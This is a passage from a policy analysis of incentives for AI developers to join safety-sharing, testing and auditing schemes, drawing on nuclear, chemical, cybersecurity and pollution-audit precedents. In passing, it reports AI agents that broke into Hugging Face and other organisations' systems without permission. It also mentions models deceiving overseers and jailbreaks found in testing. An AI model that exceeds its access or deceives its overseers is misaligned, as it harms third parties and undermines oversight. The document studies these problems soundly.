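| 2019 | 268 | 223 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 129 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 87 | 10.3 |

Membership of CISA's threat-sharing program fell by 65% in four years, although joining was free and the legal protection stayed the same. The inspector general partly blamed the lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping members that supply data, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*.

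The number of warnings depended on a few large contributors. It fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped sharing over security concerns. Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) concludes that sharing improved over 2023 and 2024, but the number of warnings in this service recovered in 2024 largely because one cybersecurity company joined. That company supplied 89% of the warnings in the collection open to all members.

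The law reduced e but did not raise b, the value of what each member receives. Members can also read warnings without contributing any, and in the model, staying silent is always the best choice under that arrangement. The members who answered the inspector general's questions found the service useful, but only 10 of the 135 approached replied.

These counts cover one government service and leave out direct sharing between companies, which the law also protects. They show that legal protection is not enough to keep a scheme active, but not how much sharing there would have been without that protection.

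The protection has also become unreliable. The law expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it through short extensions, with gaps between some of them. Companies find it hard to know whether they can rely on the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Information that companies shared before an expiry date keeps its protection, so a lapse affects only new sharing.

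An AI developer could probably use this law to report some incidents, such as a model finding a new method of attack, but probably not to report that a model had deceived its overseers without threatening any computer system. The draft of the SAFE exchange has no safe harbour, so a member would need new legislation to protect reports of such deception.

### Nuclear power: peers, insurers and shared accidents

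US electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities spends about two weeks at each plant and grades it. The companies' chief executives then hear at a closed meeting how the plants compare, so an executive whose plant is badly run has to sit with peers who know it.

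*Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) dealt with the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the directors of the company running the plant that its managers had failed, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the regulator had acted.

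Insurance gives INPO further leverage. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires the companies it covers to belong to INPO and charges well-rated plants less. A utility that left INPO would have to find other cover, so its outside option is poor.

Federal law also makes every reactor owner in the country help pay for an accident if the damage exceeds the insurance that the plant must carry, up to a limit of more than $100 million per reactor. Preventing another company's accident therefore saves an owner money, which makes r, the cost of informing a rival, negative.

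Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades. But the regulator also tightened its rules in that period, and every utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with the members.

Like the utilities, the leading AI developers are few and have reason to fear each other's accidents. But they compete for the same customers, whereas most utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies and lost nothing by helping a neighbour run its reactor safely. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, but recognised that oil companies' concern about trade secrets would make it harder to establish.

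Insurers have less influence over AI developers too. A developer with enough cash can operate without insurance, so a discount for members would persuade it to join only if the discount exceeded the cost of joining. Governments could change this by making insurance compulsory or by adopting a version of the nuclear industry's shared liability. Shared liability would give each developer a direct reason to help its rivals avoid accidents, but it would also make careful developers pay for accidents caused by careless ones.

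INPO keeps its evaluations secret. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could withhold INPO's reports on safety incidents from the public, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. The ruling probably made utilities more candid, but it also prevented people living near a reactor from reading the reports.

### Chemicals: a badge without sanctions

The US chemical industry's trade association launched its Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes of practice on pollution, accident prevention and other matters. In its early years the programme mainly offered members a better reputation, and it had no independent inspections or formal penalties for those that ignored the codes.

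In their 2000 study *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members kept their promise. They followed about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions data that plants had to report to the government. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was and compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size and type. They then compared changes over time at members' and non-members' plants.

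Companies with worse records were more likely to join. Members did not reduce their emissions faster than non-members, and some results suggest they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that industry self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

Members chose to join, so the slow improvement might reflect the kind of company that joined rather than the programme itself. In a later study of accidents, Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013) tried to correct for this and estimated that Responsible Care reduced the chance of an accident at members' plants by about two thirds. They also found that it raised members' toxic emissions. One possible explanation is that members followed the codes that prevented explosions, which wreck their own plants, but neglected those that limited pollution, which mostly harms other people.

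An AI safety pledge without inspections could have the same problem. Developers would have good reason to share ways of keeping AI agents from deleting the developers' own data, but less reason to spend money preventing misuse of their models that harms only strangers. A badge can therefore attract many members without greatly reducing the risks that most concern the public. The trade association later made members obtain independent certification, which makes the badge more meaningful but also more expensive to earn.

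### Laws that apply to members and non-members alike

According to Wei and Heim, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted incident-reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025. New York and Illinois have since followed. The main US and European laws differ in what counts as an incident and in the maximum penalty for failing to report one.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
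|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Time allowed for a report | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

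California's definition is narrow. It covers loss of control of a model, for example, only if this causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, which probably explains why state officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report it.

These laws can make staying out of a shared scheme less attractive, though none of them requires a developer to join one. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the extent to which they used outside evaluators, so customers can see which developers didn't use them. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, and developers that sign it agree to use independent evaluators in many cases. A developer that doesn't sign still has to show the European Commission that it complies with the Act, and may have to answer more questions. The last row of the first table shows this situation, where C saves the membership fee by staying out but has to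 pay a different cost.

A million-dollar fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, so SB 53 probably works more through publicity than through its penalties. The EU's fines are large enough to affect a developer's decision directly.

Data-breach laws provide some evidence that reporting duties can change what companies do. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Aniket Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there used the exemption even when thieves had taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

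### Would broader duties make developers share less?

The Frontier Model Forum argues that lawmakers should leave the reporting of near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) to voluntary channels. It fears that broad reporting duties would discourage developers from sharing early warnings and produce so many reports that officials would overlook the serious ones. It also wants the companies that must report to help write the definitions. The Forum's members would be among those required to report, so they have an interest in a narrow duty, though that does not make the argument wrong.

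In September 2026, GovAI recommended that reporting duties cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases, and developers would have to preserve specified data and plan repairs. GovAI also suggested pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.

The incident-sharing model helps show when the Forum's fear is justified. In the group of six, each member gains 3.5 by joining and reporting. Suppose that whatever members share also reaches a regulator, and the reporter loses g through fines and extra scrutiny, while a developer that stays out can keep its incidents from the regulator. Joining is then worth 3.5 − g, and nobody joins if g is above 3.5.

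If the law makes every developer report the incident and developers obey it, each bears g whether it joins or not, so g does not affect the decision to join. The duty could even encourage sharing, because a developer that has already investigated an incident and written it up for the government can send the report to its peers with little extra work. If this reduces the remaining exposure cost from 4 to 1, the scheme becomes worthwhile with two members instead of four.

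The Forum's argument is strongest when joining makes a regulator more likely to learn about an incident, and weakest when the reporting duty already applies to everyone and officials can enforce it. Lawmakers could address the first case by stating that sharing a report with other developers does not count as evidence that a reportable incident occurred.

The cybersecurity figures do not suggest that reporting duties drive members away. More than three quarters of the fall in membership between 2020 and 2024 happened in 2021, before Congress passed the 2022 law that requires companies to report cyber incidents. *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works but Barriers Remain*, from the law firm Wiley, criticises that law and warns that its definitions could create new barriers to sharing.

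Aviation has had both compulsory accident reports and voluntary reports of lesser problems for half a century. This supports the Forum's case for keeping the two channels separate, but it also shows that people will report voluntarily when other reports are compulsory. The railways show the risk of relying on voluntary reports alone. Firms can also evade compulsory reporting. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers that used unclear rules to avoid handing over documents about safety defects, so the Forum is right that a duty to report needs precise definitions.

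Most of the available information comes from near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. A law that required reports only of serious harm would miss most chances to learn, but requiring a report of every near miss could be very expensive. If a developer had 300 near misses for each harmful incident and each report cost it 0.1, reporting the near misses would cost it 30 per harmful incident, compared with an exposure cost of 4 for the incident itself.

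*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, recommends compulsory reporting for severe, narrowly defined events and voluntary reporting for the rest. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, also favours combining the two, and would add a reporting channel for the public. This leaves open whether reporting a case like the Hugging Face break-in should be compulsory. Lawmakers could define a reportable near miss by what the AI system did, for example entering another organisation's computers without permission. Such a rule would have covered the Hugging Face break-in and need not produce an unmanageable number of reports. Anthropic searched its own test runs for such break-ins and found only three.

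The evidence also supports GovAI's proposal for independent investigations. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone. It lets companies take part in its investigations, and Wei and Heim report that companies are more willing to do so because they can see the information. US law also bars the use of the Board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although victims can still sue and rely on the underlying facts.

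### Immunity at the victims' expense

That rule limits what the report can prove in court, but the company remains responsible. This difference matters for C, which expects to lose 2 in lawsuits over what the tests reveal. If the law stopped plaintiffs from using the test results, victims would be no worse off than if C had stayed out, in which case there would be no results to use. If the law instead protected C from all lawsuits about its model, people harmed by the model would lose compensation they could have won without the tests.

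Broad immunity can also make a developer less careful. Suppose C could spend 1 on a safeguard that prevents harm of 2 to the public. If C has to compensate the victims in full, it buys the safeguard. If immunity reduces what it pays to 0.5, it doesn't buy the safeguard and the harm occurs. Total welfare, including the public's, falls by 1. A lawmaker who judged the immunity by the number of members would still see it as a success, because C had joined.

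California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have shielded certified developers from liability for harm. Connecticut's new law is more limited, according to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. In a multi-year pilot, the state can approve up to five private verifiers, whose certificates will help a developer in court without fully protecting it. This gives developers less reason to join but leaves victims with more of their rights.

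In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) also use a safe harbour to attract companies. In their formal model, the people an AI agent affects decide how much computing power it gets. They accept that a commercial company might not adopt this arrangement for its own benefit, so they cap the company's liability as long as its agent stays within approved limits. They exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from the whole scheme. A safe harbour for frontier AI developers could not copy that exclusion, because many of the tests look for those harms. But it could cover only what a developer discloses and leave liability for catastrophes unchanged. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests pairing safe harbours with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, so that a developer could not gain protection with a false report.

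### Strict tests and willing members

Organisers can also attract members by making the test easier. Suppose that a light test finds 20% of serious flaws, a standard one 50% and a strict one 80%, and that fewer developers join as the test gets harder.

| Test | Developers that join | Share of all flaws found, if outsiders' models are no worse | Share found, if each outsider has twice as many flaws |
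|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Standard | 70% | 35% | 27% |
| Strict | 30% | 24% | 14% |

The standard test finds the most flaws in both cases, even though 30% of developers refuse it. The strict test does worst if the developers who refuse it are those with the most flaws to hide. These numbers are invented, but they show why neither the number of members nor the difficulty of the test is a good measure of success by itself.

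Another drawback of the light test is that customers may not know how easy it is and may trust a certificate more than they should. This is more likely if developers can choose among competing certifiers, because a certifier that fails too many models will lose business to one that passes them.

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private verifiers, defends the model in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government would set safety standards, verifiers would check whether AI systems met them, and developers would opt in to gain trust and legal clarity. Separating these roles means a developer no longer judges itself. But LawAI objects that the developer would still choose and pay its verifier under most current proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that would make the largest developers hire one.

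The best evidence on this comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported the results in 2013. About half of the 473 factories in the sample continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they visited then reduced their pollution.

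The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from taking away the factories' choice of auditor. Pollution is also easier to recheck than the safety of an AI model. Still, the conflict of interest that LawAI describes clearly affected what auditors wrote, and fairly simple changes reduced it.

A voluntary AI scheme could copy these changes by collecting fees in a common fund and letting the organiser assign the evaluators. Some developers might then leave, which the factories in Gujarat could not do because their audits were compulsory. The organiser could let each developer reject one or two evaluators, such as ones that worked for a rival, without letting the developer choose the most lenient.

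LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a model's danger would lose its own money, so it would have reason to test the model properly. This works best for accidents that are common enough for insurers to learn from and small enough for them to pay for. An insurer can lose no more than its policy limit or its total assets, so it has too little reason to worry about a catastrophe that would cost far more. Insurers also have no long record of AI accidents from which to set premiums.

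### Joining under threat

As with the safety seal, developers may join a scheme only because staying out would be worse. If staying out left C 10 worse off than before the scheme, C would join even if membership left it 9 worse off. Its decision to join would then be almost no evidence that the scheme was worth having.

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested in 1969 that a threat makes refusing worse than it would have been in the normal and morally expected course of events. The legal protection in the first table is an offer by this measure, since C can refuse it and be no worse off. The legal requirement is harder to classify. Normally, C could have released its model without a test. But if developers owe the public a reasonable check before they release a dangerous model, making C pay for one takes away nothing it was entitled to.

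How much choice a developer still has depends on the alternative to joining. If it can meet the same legal standard in another way at a similar cost, it can choose how to comply, but not whether to. If the only alternative is to stop selling its models, membership is in effect a licence. US utilities are close to that position with INPO, which they set up themselves but cannot easily leave. The coercion that Dixit and Olson outline is milder, because it could make people bargain without dictating the terms.

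Compulsion may well be justified when a test protects the public and developers would otherwise refuse it. But organisers should then judge the scheme by what it finds and prevents, since many developers may have joined only because the penalty was large. They can also look at whether members do more than the minimum. A developer that reports a near miss when no law requires it to, or gives evaluators more access than the rules require, probably sees some benefit in the scheme itself.

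## Which AI developers have joined so far

By December 2026, eight large American technology companies had joined at least one scheme for sharing safety information or letting outsiders examine their AI. None of these schemes uses members' reported valuations to pick the decision that maximises total welfare. The membership lists are therefore only indirect evidence about welfare-maximising mechanisms, though they show which terms companies were willing to accept.

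| Company | Frontier Model Forum sharing agreement | US government testing agreement | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | 2026 | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Not named | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Not named | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | 2026 | Safety chapter only | Yes |
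| Nvidia | No | Not named | No | Yes |

The Forum's membership is as of May 2026, and the EU list is as of August 2025. "Not named" means neither the 2024 nor the May 2026 round of testing agreements included the company.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have joined all four schemes. Each of the other five companies is missing from at least one, and no two are missing from the same combination of schemes. A company's general attitude to safety therefore can't fully explain which schemes it joins, and the terms of each scheme probably matter too.

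### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement that lets them share three kinds of information (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). It covers flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as groups trying to steal or tamper with a model; and dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or at helping to make biological weapons.

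A member may use the information it receives only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including evaluations, threat detection and defences against known attacks. For example, a company could train its model to resist a jailbreak that a rival found, but could not use the rival's information to make the model better at coding. In the incident-sharing model, this limit reduces r, the cost of informing a rival. The limit is hard to enforce because engineers who learn how a rival's model behaves cannot forget it when they return to other work.

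The Forum also spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. Its arrangements are meant to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, and they reduce e, the exposure cost of a report.

Members have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum has also used this material to write guidance and build test datasets for prompts about biology and cybersecurity that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. It planned to publish more about these resources later in the year. The update does not give the number of reports or name the companies that supplied them, so one or two members might have provided nearly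 everything.

The Forum's public accounts also leave open whether a member must contribute in order to read what others share. If members can read without contributing, the incident-sharing model predicts that nobody in a group of six will report when a report costs 6.5. But sharing a jailbreak probably costs a company less than sharing an account of its own accident. If the exposure cost is 2 instead of 4, and protecting each rival is again worth 0.5 to the sharer, a member gains 2.5 by telling five rivals, so it would share even if it got nothing in return.

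For the same reason, the Forum's first year is weak evidence that members would report their own serious failures. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's public announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, although both companies belong to the Forum. OpenAI had known for only a day that its models were responsible, so the episode does not show that the Forum's private channel failed.

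xAI is the most obvious American absentee, and the Forum has no Chinese members. In February the Forum said it would try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this. New members would bring more information to read, but they would also give the existing ones more people to trust with attacks that criminals could reuse.

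### SAFE, without OpenAI and Anthropic

Members of the proposed SAFE exchange would have to share more damaging information. They would report any case in which an AI system entered another organisation's systems without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after the AI's operator suspected it had no permission. They would also report some near misses. Axios quotes the draft as saying that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so an operator that mistook a live system for a simulated one would still have to report what its AI had done.

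Members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible data exposure, according to Cybersecurity Dive, in addition to the deadlines for reporting to the exchange. Government agencies could take part as observers, with no control over the exchange. Their presence might make a cautious company share less, because an official who learns of an incident there could then ask about it outside the exchange.

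The Open Secure AI Alliance published the SAFE draft for comment on 4 August 2026. Staff from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped to write it, and the Linux Foundation hosts the discussion. There has been no public sign since then that SAFE has begun taking reports. The alliance's 120 or more organisations support a proposal, which commits them to much less than membership of SAFE would.

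OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had caused the best-known incidents, were not in the alliance when it published the draft. The incident-sharing model would predict this for a developer with many more incidents than its peers. With the earlier values, a member of a group of 120 loses by joining if it has more than about 3.7 times as many incidents as each of the others. Most organisations in the alliance probably have far fewer AI agents in tests or in use than OpenAI does. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly refused to join, and both might join if the final terms suit them.

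The alliance is counting on cybersecurity's existing habit of sharing to make up for the missing safe harbour. "There's been very little pushback," Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios, adding that companies want to share. Security staff at competing firms do warn each other about attackers. It is less clear that companies would share their own mistakes, since a SAFE report could show the sender to be at fault rather than the victim of an attack. The habit of sharing also wasn't enough to keep companies in the US government's free service for exchanging warnings, even though that service came with legal protection.

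Nvidia is also in an unusual position because it sells chips to nearly everyone in the industry. It benefits if customers trust AI agents, and few of the embarrassing reports would be about Nvidia. The companies with more to report face growing legal risk. OpenAI is already the target of a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic has warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

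SAFE's organisers model it on NASA's aviation reporting system, which relies on voluntary reports. Justin Boitano, another Nvidia executive, compared the software that surrounds an AI agent and logs its actions to an aircraft's flight recorder, but flight recorders mainly serve official accident investigations. SAFE's draft would impose deadlines and require members to preserve evidence, as an official investigation might, without giving them the protection that encourages people to report to NASA.

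### Testing by government institutes

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the US government's AI safety institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with it, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models, and in 2024 the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

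These tests give developers benefits that outsiders don't get. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US institute had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate websites for its user. Combined with a known method of attack, they could have let an intruder take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse. Government testers can also draw on secret knowledge of weapons and hacking that companies can't obtain elsewhere.

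A developer that joins keeps most of this benefit, so the spillover rate is low and the developer has little reason to wait for others to join. Its exposure is also fairly low, because it hears about a flaw before the public does and can often fix it first.

At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading developers endorsed government testing of models before release. But the following April, Politico reported that most had not yet given the British institute pre-release access. The 2024 tests took place after that report.

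A June 2026 executive order added a voluntary pre-release review of up to 30 days for the models with the strongest hacking abilities. The order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In August officials discussed a framework for these evaluations with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but would not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026).

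Secrecy may be justified if the tests describe dangerous attacks, and it makes taking part less risky for developers. But it also means customers can't tell which developers had a review or what it covered, so their suspicion no longer puts pressure on developers to join.

### The EU code and Meta's refusal

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more signatories than the American schemes. By August 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. No major Chinese developer was on the European Commission's list.

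The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models and contains the duties on outside evaluation and incident reports. A company that signs the code accepts detailed commitments in exchange for a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission can also take those commitments into account when it sets a fine.

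Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said other parts would harm innovation and called the copyright rules an overreach.

xAI's choice is informative because it separates the safety terms from the rest. If the code had been all or nothing, xAI might have stayed out, and its absence would have looked like a refusal of safety duties. Meta's refusal is harder to interpret for that reason, since it covered the whole code. Google signed everything but warned that the code might slow AI development in Europe, so a signature doesn't prove that a company thought the scheme a good one either.

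Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, so it must have expected the burden of the code's extra commitments to outweigh the benefit of easier compliance. A legal duty therefore makes a voluntary code more attractive only if the code is a less burdensome way of meeting that duty than the alternatives.

### The White House accord and its December deadlines

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an AI safety accord of less than 400 words with President Donald Trump. The companies promised to put internal controls on their models, including controls to stop the models from hacking other systems, and to have an internal team oversee this work. They also promised to hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator and have a board committee review the findings.

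The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and according to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The companies were already taking, or had committed to, some of the promised measures (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

More than 30 people attended, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), but only the six companies signed. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos were among those who did not sign. AFP notes Microsoft's absence from the signatories without giving a reason. Microsoft probably does not object to outside scrutiny in general, since it had agreed to government testing four months earlier and had signed the EU code.

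Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed the accord and circulated the draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it, according to Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). So Meta, which turned down the European code, was the chief author of the American accord. The two documents differ in detail, length and whether they are backed by a regulator that can impose fines.

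On 3 December the six signatories agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX has absorbed xAI and now appears in its place.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | A safety-monitoring team of its own, an outside auditor, and a public timetable for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Basic company standards for the controls and, if possible, a compliance review by an independent committee of the board |

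The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. None of the five promises concerns publishing what the auditors find. Each company hires its own auditor, an arrangement that led to false readings in Gujarat's factories. A developer that already works with outside evaluators, such as Anthropic with METR, may need to change very little.

The signatories described the accord modestly. Zuckerberg called it "a start" that the whole industry could accept, and Elon Musk of xAI said the companies had essentially agreed to grade each other's homework. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked who would punish a company that broke its word, and pointed out that an audit will not stop an incident. But he thought companies could not ignore such a code while demands for regulation were growing. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a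 change in the race between developers would reduce the danger.

The accord gives signatories no information, tests or legal protection that other companies lack, though it may earn them political goodwill and some influence over later rules. The main drawback of refusing, as Barbry's second point describes, is that a company might look careless just as politicians are deciding whether to regulate it.

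The government has kept up that pressure. Trump appointed four officials to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In October its leaders still warned AI companies that late notification and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of the four, Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of hacks, breaches and jailbreaks. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. It has until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology.

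### A standards body that three developers are planning

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. Its planned work includes setting standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Certification could make the accord's audits more meaningful, because a company could no longer present any consultant it chose as an auditor.

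The three companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. The government may still have some role, since the task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, could let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

The companies have modelled the plan on FINRA, which can discipline US brokerage firms because federal law requires nearly all those that deal with the public to belong to it. But an AI developer could leave a private standards body and keep selling its models, so a standard strict enough to matter might drive out the companies that most need it.

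Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks such a body would need substantial funding and expects the industry to provide most of it. If the body published its standards, outsiders could use them without paying. Three large founders could probably afford to fund the body anyway, much as A and B can run the testing programme without C.

The Straits Times (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* that Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Canadian developer outside the group, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. His worry makes economic sense. As with the safety seal, a small company might pay for certification only to keep its customers, and the founders would win business from any rival that could not afford the fee. High membership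 would then reflect the founders' market power as much as the scheme's value.

This doesn't show that the three companies intend to exclude anyone. They have not published the body's membership rules, fees or enforcement powers. The danger would be smaller if small developers paid lower fees and had a real say in the standards.

### How far the pattern fits the theory

According to the theory, a developer may join because of benefits that outsiders don't get, low exposure, a small group in which each member matters, political pressure, or a legal duty that makes staying out burdensome. The schemes combine these reasons differently.

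| Scheme | What only members get | Exposure | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Rivals' jailbreaks and warnings | Low | Nothing compulsory |
| SAFE (draft) | Analysis of incidents and early warnings | High | Nothing compulsory |
| Government testing | Expert tests of their own models | Fairly low | Political pressure |
| EU code | An easier way to show compliance | Fairly high | A law with large fines |
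| White House accord | Perhaps political goodwill | Low so far | Political pressure |

Low exposure is the explanation that best fits which schemes developers have joined. Among schemes without legal backing, the leading developers have joined those that keep their failures private or let them choose the auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic have not joined the alliance behind SAFE, under which they would be asked to report their failures promptly without legal protection. The EU code, the only scheme in the table backed by law, is also the only one that combines fairly high exposure with wide membership.

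But developers helped to write several of these terms. Meta's chief executive drafted the accord, and the Forum negotiated its agreement with its members' own lawyers. Unsurprisingly, companies accepted terms they had written themselves. Their membership shows what they are comfortable with, but it is unclear how many would have joined if somebody else had set a more demanding standard. Anthropic let METR publish a critical review, accepting more exposure than any of these American schemes requires, which suggests that at least one developer would have joined.

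Exclusive benefits explain fairly well why developers joined the Forum and the government tests, but not why they signed the accord, since its signatories received none. Group size is also a poor guide to participation. The Forum has six members and the accord has six signatories, which fits the theory that large groups suffer more from free-riding, but the EU code attracted more than two dozen companies. Free-riding matters less under the code because a company that stays out still has to comply with the law.

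Political pressure probably contributed to the accord, which followed months of disclosures about AI agents breaking into other organisations. Microsoft and Amazon attended the same lunch but did not sign, possibly because the pressure fell mainly on companies whose own models had caused trouble. AFP names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as having admitted to such incidents, and all three signed. Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed, though AFP does not name them.

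These comparisons rest on very few cases. The same eight companies appear repeatedly, they watch each other's decisions, and three of them usually move together. A company may also have joined for several reasons at once. OpenAI could have signed the accord to please the president, to reassure investors before selling shares, to prevent a law, and because its staff thought the controls were sensible. Its signature alone doesn't reveal which of these reasons mattered.

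The lists also don't show what members do after joining. None of these schemes publishes the share of its members' incidents that are reported to it, so outsiders can't distinguish a member that reports everything from one that reports nothing. The government tests have a few documented repairs, but the only evidence for the Forum is its own general statements.

The membership lists also cannot show whether a scheme that paid each member for its contribution would work. Existing schemes make no such payments, so their membership shows only whether companies join when doing so seems to benefit them on balance. Nobody has tried to run a truthful payment rule, so the deficit it would create has not arisen.

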